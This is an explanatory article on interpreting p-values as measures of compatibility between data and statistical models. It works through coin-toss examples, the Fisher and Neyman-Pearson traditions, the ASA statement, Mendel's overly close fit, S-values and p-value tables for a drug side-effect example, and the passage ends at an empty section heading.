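# P-values as measures of compatibility between data and hypotheses

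## What a p-value is

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers compute from data to judge a hypothesis. Medical researchers use p-values to judge whether a drug had an effect, and physicists use them to judge whether a bump in their readings is more than noise. The smaller the p-value, the more unusual the data would be if the hypothesis and the researcher's other assumptions were true. Many fields and journals treat a finding as established only when its p-value falls below a threshold, usually 0.05. Statisticians largely agree on how to calculate p-values, but they have disagreed for most of a century about what conclusions p-values justify.

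### The parts of the calculation

A researcher starts with a target hypothesis (H), the claim being evaluated, such as "the treatment has no effect". When the claim is that an effect is zero, as it usually is, statisticians call it the null hypothesis. H alone is not enough to predict the data, so the researcher also needs background assumptions (A): that patients were assigned to treatment at random, that one patient's outcome did not influence another's, that the measurements follow a distribution of a certain shape, and that the results were reported honestly. H and A together make up the model.

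A model in this sense is a recipe for producing data. Gelman (2023), in *4 different meanings of p-value (and how my thinking has changed)*, borrows a colleague's description of the null hypothesis as "a specific random number generator". Run it many times and it gives many imaginary data sets. To compare them with the real one, the researcher picks a test statistic (T), a single number that grows as the data move away from what the model predicts. The values that T would take across the imaginary data sets, with how often it would take each, form the reference distribution. The p-value is the probability, if the whole model were correct, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. With t for the observed value:

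p = P(T ≥ t, if H and A are both true)

### Sixty heads in a hundred tosses

Someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. H is "the coin is fair", meaning that it lands heads with probability one half. A fair coin should give about 50 heads, so a natural test statistic is the distance from 50, which here is 10. If the tosses are also independent of each other, all 2^100 possible sequences of heads and tails are equally probable, and the probability of exactly k heads is the share of sequences that contain k heads:

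P(k heads) = [100! / (k! × (100 − k)!)] / 2^100

Adding this up from k = 60 to k = 100 gives 0.02844, the figure Ligare (2020) reports in *Monte Carlo simulation of a simple experiment*. A result of 40 heads or fewer would count just as much against fairness, and by symmetry it has the same probability. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2 × 0.02844 ≈ 0.057. Ligare also simulated 10,000 sets of 100 fair tosses, and 249 of them had 60 heads or more.

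The p-value includes results beyond 60, which did not happen, because a low probability for the exact result is not by itself a sign of misfit. The probability of exactly 60 heads is only 0.011, but the probability of exactly 50, the best possible fit, is only 0.08, and any particular sequence of 100 tosses is far less probable than either. Including the tail shows how the observed distance ranks among all the distances that the model allows. Some critics reject this step. *Facts, Values and Quanta* objects that the standard analysis lumps the sequence that occurred with others that did not, and counts this among the analysis's logical obscurities.

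Many textbooks approximate the exact calculation with a bell curve. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 5, so 60 is two standard deviations from 50, and the approximate p-value is 0.046. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) uses this approximation, so it lists 60 heads in 100 tosses among results that barely lead to rejection at the 5 percent level, although the exact p-value is above 0.05.

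### What the 0.057 rests on

Besides the hypothesis that the coin is fair, the calculation needs all of the following:

- The tosses are independent. Suppose instead that each toss had a 60 percent chance of repeating the one before. Heads and tails would still be equally common in the long run, but a result as far from 50 as this one would turn up about 12 percent of the time.
- The chance of heads stays the same from the first toss to the last.
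- Whoever kept the tally recorded every toss correctly and threw none away.
- The tosser settled on 100 tosses beforehand, and did not stop because the result looked good.
- The researcher chose to count heads before seeing the data, and did not first try the longest streak or the second half of the sequence.
- Nobody picked this result out for its p-value. If a researcher tests 20 fair coins and reports only the most lopsided, the chance of a p-value of 0.057 or lower is about 69 percent.

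The stopping plan is the easiest of these to overlook. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a small example in which the same data yield different p-values under two stopping plans. A scientist wants to know whether a coin favours heads, and receives a record of eight past tosses (two heads, a tail, then five heads) that doesn't say why the tossing ended. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives seven or more heads in eight tosses, which is 9/256, or 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gets there within eight tosses, which is 20/256, or 0.078.

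Stopping a study as soon as the p-value looks good makes false findings more common. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated runs of a survey experiment in which respondents chose between profiles at random, so there was no effect to find. An analyst who recomputed the ordinary p-value as the answers came in, and declared a finding the first time it reached 0.05, would have been wrong far more than 5 percent of the time. Lew (2013), in *To P or not to P*, argues that stopping rules affect a p-value only if the analyst adjusts the calculation for them, and that they do not change its meaning as evidence. But Lew also denies that p-values are error rates, and a researcher who wants to control how often such findings are false still has to account for the repeated checks.

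A p-value depends on every assumption about how the data came about, so a small one counts against the assumptions as a whole and does not show which is wrong. *Statistical Tests, P-values, Confidence Intervals, and Power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) makes this central to its definition of the p-value. A large p-value does not show that the assumptions are right, either. For example, someone who tosses a biased coin and stops only when heads and tails are equal will always report results that fit a fair coin perfectly.

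In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) tested counts of *Primula* plants from a cross that should give four types of offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. The hypothesis was that the two inherited factors separate independently and that all four types survive equally well. The p-value was between 0.01 and 0.02. Fisher then dropped the assumption of equal survival, allowing plants with crimped leaves to be less hardy, and the p-value rose above 0.2. Someone who had taken equal survival for granted might have concluded from the first p-value that the factors do not separate independently.

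### Two classical uses

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician whose textbook brought significance tests to working scientists, read the p-value as a graded measure. He saw no reason to suspect the hypothesis when the value was between 0.1 and 0.9, and he took a value below 0.02 as a strong indication that the hypothesis failed to account for all the facts. He suggested a conventional line at 0.05, which 60 heads just fails to reach. He called it a fallacy to believe that a high p-value verifies a hypothesis, and he held that a value above 0.999 disproves one as definitely as a value of 0.001, because so close a fit is just as rare. *Confusion Over Measures of Evidence (p's) Versus Errors (α's)* (Hubbard and Bayarri, 2003) describes Fisher's p-value as inductive evidence against the null hypothesis, which is stronger when the value is smaller. His grading was fairly coarse in 1925, however,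 when he wrote that it made no practical difference whether a clearly significant p-value was 0.01 or 0.000001.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. They looked instead for a "rule of behaviour" that would not lead its user wrong too often in the long run. In its simplest form, the user fixes a cutoff in advance, rejects H if the test statistic passes it, and accepts H if not. The rule can fail by rejecting a true hypothesis (a Type I error, with probability α) or by accepting a false one (a Type II error, with probability β). The power of the test, 1 − β, is its probability of rejecting a false hypothesis, and to compute it the user must name an alternative. For the coin, a symmetric rule that keeps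 α below 0.05 rejects fairness at 61 heads or more, or at 39 or fewer, which makes α about 0.035. The rule accepts fairness at 60 heads, just as it would at 50. Against a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, its power is only about 46 percent.

Textbooks usually teach a blend of Fisher's approach and the Neyman-Pearson approach without mentioning that they were separate. Hubbard and Bayarri call this blend an anonymous hybrid that neither side would have approved, and they trace much of the confusion about p-values to it. The user chooses α before the data exist, and it describes a procedure, whereas p is calculated from the data. In the Neyman-Pearson approach, the p-value can be defined as the smallest α at which the chosen family of tests would reject the hypothesis. Gelman lists this definition separately from the tail probability. Both definitions give 0.057 for the coin, but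 they can give different numbers in more complicated problems.

### The inversion fallacy

The most common mistake about p-values is the inversion fallacy, which is to confuse the probability of the data given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data. *Facts, Values and Quanta* gives the example of Alice, who wins a lottery with about 17 million tickets. If the draw was fair, her chance of winning was one in 17 million, but nobody concludes that there is only one chance in 17 million that the draw was fair.

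This mistake is harder to notice with p-values. Given p = 0.057 for the coin, a reader may suppose that there is a 5.7 percent chance that the coin is fair, or that the 60 heads were just luck. These are the first two of the 25 misinterpretations that Greenland and colleagues listed. The second is a variant of the first, because if chance alone produced the 60 heads, then the coin was fair and every background assumption held. The p-value is calculated by assuming all of this, so it cannot give the probability that it is true. The probability that the coin is fair would depend on how plausible a biased coin was beforehand and on how well the bias would account for 60 heads, and neither of those goes into a p-value.

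The exact probability of getting 60 heads or more is 0.02844, so we would expect about 284 of the 10,000 sets in Ligare's simulation to have that many. The program produced 249. The two-sided p-value for a gap of that size is between 0.03 and 0.04, but this does not mean there was only a 3 or 4 percent chance that the program simulated a fair coin properly.

### The American Statistical Association's statement

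In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) published a statement on p-values, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. More than two dozen experts helped, agreeing on some points and disagreeing intensely on others. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out six principles. The first is that p-values "can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model". The second is that they do not measure the probability that the hypothesis under study is true, or the probability that random chance alone produced the data.

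Under its first principle, the ASA explained that such incompatibility can cast doubt on the null hypothesis or on the underlying assumptions. Philip Stark, a Berkeley statistician who was among the experts the ASA thanked, objected to separating the two. In *The Value of p-Values*, Stark (2016) holds that the null hypothesis is the complete set of assumptions behind the calculation, H and A together. In his plain-language version, a p-value helps to assess one explanation of the data. If the p-value is small, either the explanation is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened. Stark's view is logically sound, since the 0.057 belongs to the whole list of assumptions about the coin and not to fairness alone. Separate names for H and A are still useful in practice, because a scientist who gets a small p-value next wants to know which part failed, as Fisher did with the primulas.

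The physicist Giulio D'Agostini thought that the ASA had not gone far enough. In *The Waves and the Sigmas* (2016), he objects to the first principle on the grounds that a result cannot be incompatible with a model that can produce it. This is true of strict contradiction, but the ASA wrote of *how* incompatible the data are, which is a matter of degree. His objection to the second principle is harder to dismiss. That principle is that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, and the ASA remarked that many researchers would like a p-value to tell them whether it is. D'Agostini replies that people naturally ask this question and will go on misreading any method that does not answer it.

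## The case for reading p-values as compatibility

Supporters of the compatibility account agree that a p-value cannot show how probable a hypothesis is. They want researchers to report it only as a measure of how well the data fit the model. Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has developed the account in the most detail, often with Zad Rafi, a health researcher, and Valentin Amrhein, a zoologist. Alessandro Rovetta, an Italian researcher who campaigns against the misuse of statistical significance, has since revised parts of it.

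Part of the case is about language. To most people, a "significant" result sounds important, and a "confidence interval" sounds like something to be confident in. Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, recommend the language of compatibility instead, because it implies less and because researchers can adopt it without learning new methods or changing any numbers. Greenland (2023), in *Connecting Simple and Precise P-values to Complex and Ambiguous Realities*, thinks p-values are here to stay whatever their critics do, and compares the new language to the less harmful substitutes that helped reduce smoking.

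### From Pearson to Box

The idea is older than the term "p-value". Karl Pearson, the English statistician who devised the chi-squared test, wanted to know whether a set of counts could reasonably have come from a given theory by random sampling. Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, took the gap between the observed and the expected count in each category, squared it, divided it by the expected count, and added up the results:

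χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

He called this total a measure of the goodness of fit. He then worked out P, the probability of getting a total at least as large if the theory was right.

One of his examples came from the biologist W. F. R. Weldon, who had data on 26,306 throws of twelve dice, with a count of how many of the twelve showed a five or a six each time. For fair dice χ² was 43.87 and P was 0.000016, so Pearson concluded that the dice favoured the higher faces. Fives and sixes had come up 33.77 percent of the time, where fair dice would give 33.33 percent. When Pearson put 33.77 percent into the theory, P rose to 0.1227, and he called the throws consistent with that figure. (He had taken the figure from the same throws, which flatters the fit. A modern calculation allows for this and gives about 0.09.)

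Pearson was attacking the habit of judging fit by eye. The astronomer George Airy had used 636 observations of the Pole Star in a textbook to verify that measurement errors follow the normal curve. Pearson found that a fit as poor as Airy's would occur only about once in 71 sets of observations, even though Airy had smoothed his figures three times before presenting them. Pearson also used the word "compatible" when a curve he fitted to another set of data gave P = 0.1. He thought it not very improbable that the data were compatible with random sampling from that curve. By 1906 he was warning that a large P is not evidence that the hypothesis is correct, as Greenland and Rafi note in *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics* (2019).

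Fisher also used the word "compatible" in 1935, in a passage that Greenland (2023) quotes in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*. Each extra dose of phosphate fertiliser was expected to raise a crop's yield by less than the dose before, and Fisher wanted to know how fast the benefit fell off. He considered a series of hypotheses about the rate and asked which were compatible with the observed yields at a given level of significance. Some of the compatible rates were negative, which would mean that the benefit grew with each dose. Fisher was sorting many hypotheses by how well the same data fitted them, rather than singling out one to reject.

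Later statisticians gave this reading other names. Oscar Kempthorne and Leroy Folks called it "consonance" in 1971, and David Cox called it "consistency" in 1977, though statisticians already used that word for something unrelated. In 1980, George Box described p-values as measures of compatibility. He used Bayesian methods to draw conclusions within a model but wanted p-values for checking the model itself.

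Cox also explained why the calculation includes results more extreme than the one observed. In a 1974 textbook, he and David Hinkley argued that if the actual data count as evidence against the hypothesis, any data with a larger test statistic must count as stronger evidence against it. The test statistic therefore ranks all possible data sets from best fitting to worst. This is a reasonable answer to critics who object to counting results that did not happen, as long as they accept the ranking.

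### Where the discrepancy falls

On the compatibility account, a p-value describes where the observed discrepancy falls among those that the model would produce. Rafi and Greenland compare this to the percentile of a score on an admissions test. Greenland calls a p-value defined this way a divergence p-value, to distinguish it from the Neyman-Pearson definition in terms of error rates.

For the coin tossed 100 times, some of the positions are:

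| Heads | Distance from 50 | p-value for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 55 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.057 |
| 65 | 15 | 0.0035 |
| 70 | 20 | 0.00008 |

A p-value of 1 means no discrepancy between the data and the hypothesis, and a value near 0 means the discrepancy is large compared with what chance would usually produce. Both statements hold only for the measure the analyst chose. Suppose a coin being tested for fairness lands heads 50 times in a row and then tails 50 times. The number of heads is exactly what a fair coin would produce on average, so p = 1. If the analyst had looked at the longest streak instead, the p-value would be below one in a trillion.

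Greenland concedes this point in a reply to the statistician Michael Lavine. Lavine had imagined a model that produces numbers between 0 and 1, mostly near the two ends, with only an 8 percent chance of a number between 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5. If a single draw gives exactly 0.5, its distance from the average is zero, so a p-value based on that distance is 1, even though the model makes a number in that region improbable. A p-value based on how probable the model makes each result is 0.08 for the same draw. Greenland compares the distance-based measure to choosing trousers by leg length alone, since they may still not fit at the waist.

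A rank also doesn't show the size of the gap. Greenland says that an employer who hires from the top tenth of a class is using a rank as evidence, and that it is informative even though it doesn't show how far ahead the graduate was. This limitation matters more with p-values because the rank depends heavily on the amount of data. Sixty heads in 100 tosses gives p = 0.057. Six hundred heads in 1,000 tosses is the same 60 percent, but the p-value is below one in a billion. The second result is much less compatible with a fair coin, but it doesn't suggest that the coin is more lopsided. Judging how lopsided the coin is also requires an estimate.

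Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, describes each model as a small fictional world. The analyst works out what data would look like in a world where A and H are both true, and uses this to calculate a p-value. Anything that can happen in that world is consistent with it, so Rovetta now prefers the term "lower compatibility" to "incompatibility". Whether that world is an acceptable picture of the real one is a separate judgement that depends on knowledge of the subject, the quality of the data and the consequences of being wrong, none of which a p-value measures.

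### Compatibility and support

Suppose someone tosses a coin once and gets heads. A fair coin gives half a head on average, so heads and tails are equally far from the prediction, and p = 1 whichever comes up. The result fits a fair coin as well as any result could, but it is almost no evidence that the coin is fair, since a coin with heads on both sides would fit just as well. Greenland uses this example to separate compatibility from support, and adds that the same toss would count heavily against some hypotheses. For example, a single head would make it very hard to believe that the coin lands heads at most once in a billion tosses.

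His other example is a randomised trial in which the treated and untreated patients do equally well. The data fit "no effect" perfectly, but they also fit a trial in which the treatment worked and somebody altered the records to hide it. The reader has to rule out such alternatives before taking the data as support for "no effect", and the data alone can't do that. Greenland mentions a real case of fraud, in which 21 randomised trials that had never taken place guided medical practice for years.

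The general argument is that many models that contradict the favoured one always fit the data equally well. If we place no limits on these alternatives, they include a model in which somebody set out to produce exactly these data. That model gives the data a probability of 1, which no model of a noisy process can match. Every measure of support therefore has to leave some alternatives out. Greenland points out that this is true of the rival methods too. Likelihood methods measure support for one hypothesis relative to another, and Bayesian methods need a list of possibilities before they can assign a prior probability to each.

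A small p-value does not support any particular alternative either. Ten heads in ten tosses count against the hypothesis that the coin is not biased towards heads, because under that hypothesis the probability of ten heads is at most 1 in 1,024. The coin may be biased, but Rovetta notes that the person tossing it may instead be a magician who can make an ordinary coin land as he likes. That the coin is biased is another hypothesis to compare with the data, with its own p-value.

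The philosopher Karl Popper held that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never confirm it, and he called a theory "corroborated" when it had survived attempts to refute it. Greenland regards compatibility as weaker than corroboration. Calling a hypothesis corroborated suggests that it passed a test it might have failed. The hypothesis that a coin is fair, for example, cannot fail a test of one toss, because p = 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Compatibility implies nothing about how demanding the test was, so someone who reports only p = 1 leaves out what readers most need to know to judge how impressive the result is.

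This reading gives researchers no way to report that the data support a hypothesis. Greenland accepts that limitation because he thinks the alternative is worse. To obtain a measure of support, analysts add restrictions that make their models neat but unrealistic, and their conclusions may be reversed once somebody considers an explanation they had excluded. Some restrictions have a physical basis, however, because random assignment and careful calibration rule out some explanations before any analysis begins. Greenland agrees that tightly controlled experiments can justify stronger claims. He objects when researchers make such claims without that control, as he believes they often do in medicine.

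### The unconditional reading

Many standard statements about p-values become false when the assumptions are false. For example, a cutoff of 0.05 limits wrong rejections to 5 percent only if the background assumptions hold. *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* (2026) likewise points out that using a small p-value to reject a hypothesis is valid only if everything else in the model is true. Greenland wants a description of p-values that stays true even if the assumptions are false.

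Greenland explains this with a clock. "My clock says it's 4pm" reports an observation, and it is correct even if the clock is slow. "It is 4pm" is a claim about the time that assumes the clock is right. In the same way, an analyst can report where the observed distance falls in a distribution calculated from the model, and that report is true whether or not the model describes the real world. Greenland calls this reading of the p-value unconditional. The usual reading is conditional, because it takes the background assumptions as given and treats the p-value as a verdict on the target hypothesis alone.

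The unconditional reading remains correct even under selective reporting. If a researcher tosses 20 fair coins 100 times each and reports only the most lopsided result, 60 heads, the p-value of 0.057 badly understates the risk of a false alarm. But it still correctly describes where 60 heads falls in the distribution for one fair coin tossed 100 times. The account's caution keeps this description true, but doesn't prevent it from misleading a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 coins.

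Read unconditionally, a small p-value counts against the model as a whole, as Stark also holds. It does not show which part of the model is wrong. Philosophers know this problem from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with the theories and instruments the experimenter relies on. The unconditional reading has also spread beyond its main advocates, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, gives it as the reason recent guidance describes the p-value as a measure of compatibility between data and model.

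Greenland and Rafi take an example from physics. In 2011 a team working with a detector in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to have travelled faster than light. The discrepancy was about six standard deviations, far too large to put down to chance, and its cause turned out to be faulty equipment. Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. For the Higgs boson they wanted this from two separate experiments. Greenland cites a description of this rule as crude protection against modelling errors, and the neutrino result would have passed the five-standard-deviation threshold. A tiny p-value makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a new phenomenon or an equipment fault such as a loose cable.

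The same uncertainty affects medical studies, with more possible explanations and less control over them. In 2017 Brown and colleagues compared children whose mothers had filled prescriptions for certain antidepressants during pregnancy with children whose mothers had not. After detailed statistical adjustment for other differences between the mothers, the rate of autism diagnoses was 61 percent higher in the first group. The p-value for "no association" was 0.0505, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, and Brown and colleagues concluded that there was no association. Greenland and Rafi call this a misreading. There was an association in the data, but its source was unclear. It might have come from the drugs, from differences between the mothers that the adjustment missed, from chance, or from some combination of these.

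Large p-values need the same care. A flaw in a study can hide a real effect as easily as it can create a false one, and a researcher who wants to report no harm can choose the analysis that gives the largest p-value. Greenland and Rafi therefore take high compatibility to mean only that the test did not detect a violation of the assumptions. They also warn that the unconditional reading is no substitute for looking for violations directly, and that readers cannot check some assumptions. For example, readers cannot tell from a published table how many other analyses the researchers tried.

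Greenland and Rafi illustrate the two readings with a pair of sentences. The conditional one is that *if* the study is valid, the drug must be effective. The unconditional one is that *either* the study is invalid *or* the drug is effective. These are logically equivalent, so the change in wording adds no information. The argument for the unconditional wording is that readers tend to forget the condition "if the study is valid" by the time they reach the conclusion, and are less likely to overlook an invalid study when it is one of the two explanations given. This is a claim about psychology, so it needs evidence from readers.

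### Data that fit too well

If all the assumptions are true and the test statistic is continuous, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Fisher therefore distrusted values very close to 1 as much as values very close to 0. This uniformity also fits poorly with an account in which values near 1 indicate the highest compatibility.

The statistician Dario Gasbarra argued this point in *Discussion on the SJS invited paper by Sander Greenland* (2023). The usual chi-squared p-value is the probability, under the theory, of a total at least as large as the one observed. It falls as the data get further from the theory's predictions and rises towards 1 as they get closer, however close they get. An analyst who tried many models and kept the best-fitting one, or an assistant who adjusted the counts to please an employer, would obtain a high p-value. The data would then look highly compatible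 with the theory because of the selection or adjustment.

A famous case of this kind is Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance in peas, published in 1866. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, found that Mendel's counts agreed too well with his theory. Summed over the experiments, χ² was only about half the value expected from random variation, and Fisher put the p-value at 0.99993. If Mendel's theory was right and the counts were honest, a fit at least that close would happen about 7 times in 100,000.

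One group of experiments looked worse than the rest. Among the offspring of hybrid peas that show the dominant form of a trait, the theory predicts two mixed plants, which carry both forms, for every one that breeds true. The two kinds look alike, so Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and counted it as true-breeding if all ten showed the dominant form. But each offspring of a mixed plant has a three in four chance of showing that form, so all ten will do so with probability (3/4)^10, or 5.63 percent. Mendel should have misclassified that share of his mixed plants, which would lower the expected ratio to about 1.7 to 1. His counts were closer to the 2 to 1 he had in mind. Fisher concluded that most of the data had been "falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations", and blamed an unknown assistant.

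Greenland accepts that the usual p-value does not detect any of this. He explains that an analyst who looks only at large distances is in effect treating "nobody made the data fit" as a background assumption, and the test cannot detect when that assumption fails. If the analyst knows how the overfitting came about, for instance because a computer program picked the best of several models, simulating that selection gives the correct reference distribution. If the analyst doesn't know, or suspects tampering, Greenland would move the assumption into the target hypothesis and count both tails, so that unusually short distances lower the p-value just as unusually long ones do. Mendel's p-value of 0.99993 then becomes 2 × 0.00007, or about 0.00014.

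This works only when there are enough separate counts. With a single count, such as the number of heads in 100 tosses, the best possible fit is also the most common result, so exactly 50 heads is no reason for suspicion. With 84 counts that can vary independently, roughly what Fisher had, some will almost certainly differ from their expected values, and a near-perfect match to all of them is very rare. Greenland sets the minimum at three degrees of freedom, or three counts that are free to vary. With fewer, the analyst would have to split the data more finely before the second tail could be useful.

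Gasbarra does not think counting both tails solves the problem. The two-tailed p-value is highest when the χ² total is at its median, where half of all genuine data sets would fit better and half worse. Any departure from the median then counts as some evidence against the theory, even a departure towards a closer fit. Data that matched every prediction exactly would get a p-value of 0, but Greenland requires in his main paper that data with no discrepancy get a p-value of 1.

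Greenland uses a geometric argument to defend the use of both tails. He pictures the data sets that the model would typically produce as a cloud of noise around its predictions. With many counts, nearly all of the cloud lies some way out from the centre, so a data set at the centre is as far from the bulk of it as one at the edge. This is correct and justifies using both tails, but it changes what the scale measures from distance to the predictions to distance from typical noise. Data with a high p-value on the first scale can have a very low one on the second, as Mendel's did. Readers can't tell what "highly compatible" means in a report unless the analyst states which discrepancies the test could have detected.

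Fisher looked at the other tail in Mendel's case because he was suspicious. He had noticed the close fit as a student in 1911, and thought then that Mendel might have unconsciously sorted doubtful plants in his own favour. Greenland remarks that trustworthy records of how Mendel collected his data might have prevented the suspicion, and the close fit would then have seemed like improbable luck.

The p-value did not show what had gone wrong either. *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (2011), by Pires and Branco, explains the same figures without assuming deliberate fraud. They suggest that Mendel may have repeated some experiments and reported the results that agreed best with his theory. A researcher who did every experiment twice and published the better fit would get p-values above 0.9 in 19 percent of cases, instead of the expected 10 percent. Mendel also left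 out some small batches of plants whose ratios, by his own account, differed from what he expected.

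## S-values, compatibility intervals and p-value curves

The compatibility account does not change how p-values are calculated, but Rafi and Greenland want researchers to present the results differently. They recommend translating p-values into coin tosses, reading confidence intervals as ranges of compatible values, and plotting p-values for many hypotheses instead of reporting only one. Rovetta (2025) gives an example simple enough to illustrate all three in *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference*. Someone developing a drug estimates its effect on the risk of a severe side effect. The risk ratio is the risk with the drug divided by the risk in the comparison group, so 1.00 means no effect and 0.50 means that the drug halves the risk. The estimated risk ratio is 0.63, with a 95 percent interval from 0.40 to 1.00.

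### Counting in coin tosses

Rafi and Greenland imagine a gambler who is about to bet on tails and wants to make sure that the coin isn't biased towards heads. The gambler tosses it s times as a check, and it lands heads every time. If the coin has no such bias, the probability of this is at most 1/2^s, which is 1/2 for one toss, 1/4 for two and about 0.001 for ten. The longer the run, the stronger the reason not to bet. To find the run of heads that matches a given p-value, set the two probabilities equal and solve for s:

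p = 1/2^s, so s = log2(1/p) = −log2(p)

The S-value is calculated from the p-value as S = −log₂(p). It is also called the surprisal, although that name may itself be misread. The formula comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to record one toss of a fair coin. A test with p = 0.25 supplies 2 bits of information against the model.

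| p-value | S-value (bits) | Nearest run of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 0.005 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 0.0000003 | 21.7 | 22 |

The last row is the five-standard-deviation rule of particle physics. The 60 heads in 100 tosses, with p = 0.057, come to 4.1 bits, about the same as four heads in four tosses. The gambler is only worried about heads. For someone equally suspicious of four tails, who has to count both, four heads have a p-value of 0.125, or 3 bits. *S Values*, from the documentation of the statistical software package marginaleffects, explains the conversion with the same four tosses.

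The 0.05 threshold looks less impressive in these units, and Cole, Edwards and Greenland (2020), in *Surprise!*, use them to cast doubt on conventional cutoffs. Rafi and Greenland ask readers to imagine a disease from which half of all patients recover untreated. If four patients took a new treatment and all recovered, that would be 4 bits of information against the hypothesis that the treatment does nothing, and hardly anyone would recommend it on that basis. This vivid comparison also draws on other things readers know. People distrust a study of four patients partly because those patients may have been unusual, and four heads in a row rarely make anyone suspect a coin because biased coins are rare. Neither reason applies automatically to a large trial with p = 0.05.

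### Equal steps in p

The difference in bits between two results depends on the ratio of their p-values, because log2(1/p₂) − log2(1/p₁) = log2(p₁/p₂). Going from 0.04 to 0.01 divides the p-value by four and adds 2 bits. Going from 0.94 to 0.91 is the same change in p-value but adds only about 0.05 bits. Near the usual threshold of 0.05, a p-value of 0.04 has about 0.6 bits more against the hypothesis than one of 0.06, which is less than one extra coin toss. Every p-value between 0.025 and 0.10 is within one bit of 0.05. A rule that treats 0.04 as a discovery and 0.06 as a failure therefore sharply separates results that are nearly the same.

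Rafi (2018), in *P-values Are Tough And S-values Can Help*, uses standard deviations to show how the p-value scale is uneven. Results that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations from the prediction have p-values of 1, 0.32, 0.046 and 0.003, so each step lowers the p-value by a different amount. The same results have S-values of 0, 1.7, 4.5 and 8.5 bits against the hypothesis, so these steps are unequal too, and they get larger. The S-value scale is even only in that each extra bit halves the p-value. Rafi calls the S-value "merely a logarithmic transformation" and does not consider it superior to the p-value.

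S-values have some practical advantages over p-values. An S-value gets larger as the fit gets worse, as people expect of a measure of evidence against something. It is also hard to mistake for the probability that a hypothesis is true, because it is greater than 1 whenever the p-value is below 0.5. Bits from independent events can also be added, because the probabilities of those events multiply.

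Adding up bits across studies needs care because, even when the model is correct, each study supplies about 1.4 bits against it on average. Ten sound studies of a true hypothesis would therefore add up to about 14 bits. To account for this, Rafi and Greenland compare the total with a reference distribution that moves upwards as the number of studies grows. By that calculation, two independent studies, each with p = 0.05, have a combined p-value of 0.017, which is 5.8 bits rather than the 8.6 given by simple addition.

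### Testing more than "no effect"

Researchers usually report a p-value only for the hypothesis of no effect. Amrhein and Greenland (2022), in *Discuss practical importance of results based on interval estimates and p-value functions*, call this habit "nullism" and want researchers to report p-values for other effect sizes too. Readers can often calculate these themselves from a published interval.

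For the side-effect example, it is easier to use logarithms, because halving a risk and doubling it are then equally far from no effect. The natural logarithms of the interval's limits, 0.40 and 1.00, are −0.916 and 0. If the log of the estimate follows a bell curve, a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side (the standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimate). The standard error is therefore 0.916 / (2 × 1.96), or about 0.234. To test any hypothetical risk ratio R, we measure its distance from the estimate in standard errors:

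z = (ln 0.63 − ln R) / 0.234

The p-value is the probability that a bell curve produces a value at least this far from zero in either direction. For R = 0.80, the two logarithms are 0.239 apart, which is 1.02 standard errors. This gives p = 0.31, or 1.7 bits. The other values come from the same calculation:

| Hypothetical risk ratio | Effect on the risk | p-value | Bits against it |
|---|---|---|---|
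| 0.50 | halves it | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 0.63 | lowers it by 37 percent | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | lowers it by 20 percent | 0.31 | 1.7 |
| 1.00 | none | 0.048 | 4.4 |
| 1.20 | raises it by 20 percent | 0.006 | 7.4 |

Of the first four hypotheses in the table, "no effect" fits the data worst, even though many researchers would report that they found no effect on the side effect because the interval reaches 1.00. The data provide nearly 3 more bits of evidence against no effect than against the drug halving the risk. Because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40, a 60 percent reduction in risk is as compatible with the data as no effect, and every effect between those two is more compatible.

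Whether the result is called statistically significant also depends on digits lost in rounding. An upper limit reported as 1.00 could have been 0.996, which would make the result significant, or 1.004, which would not. The difference between the two S-values, in bits, would be tiny.

The study of autism and antidepressants in pregnancy is a real case of the same kind. Its 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two autism rates ran from 0.997 to 2.59. Rafi and Greenland calculate 4.3 bits of information against "no association", the published conclusion, and only 1.4 bits against a doubling of the rate. They would have reported that every value from no increase to a 160 percent increase had a p-value above 0.05, and that the result was imprecise but consistent with earlier studies, which had found an increase of about 70 percent.

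The numbers in the side-effect example don't establish that the drug is protective, because they were calculated as if the background assumptions were true. If healthier patients were more likely to get the drug, for example, the estimate could easily be 0.63 for a drug that does nothing.

### From p-values to an interval

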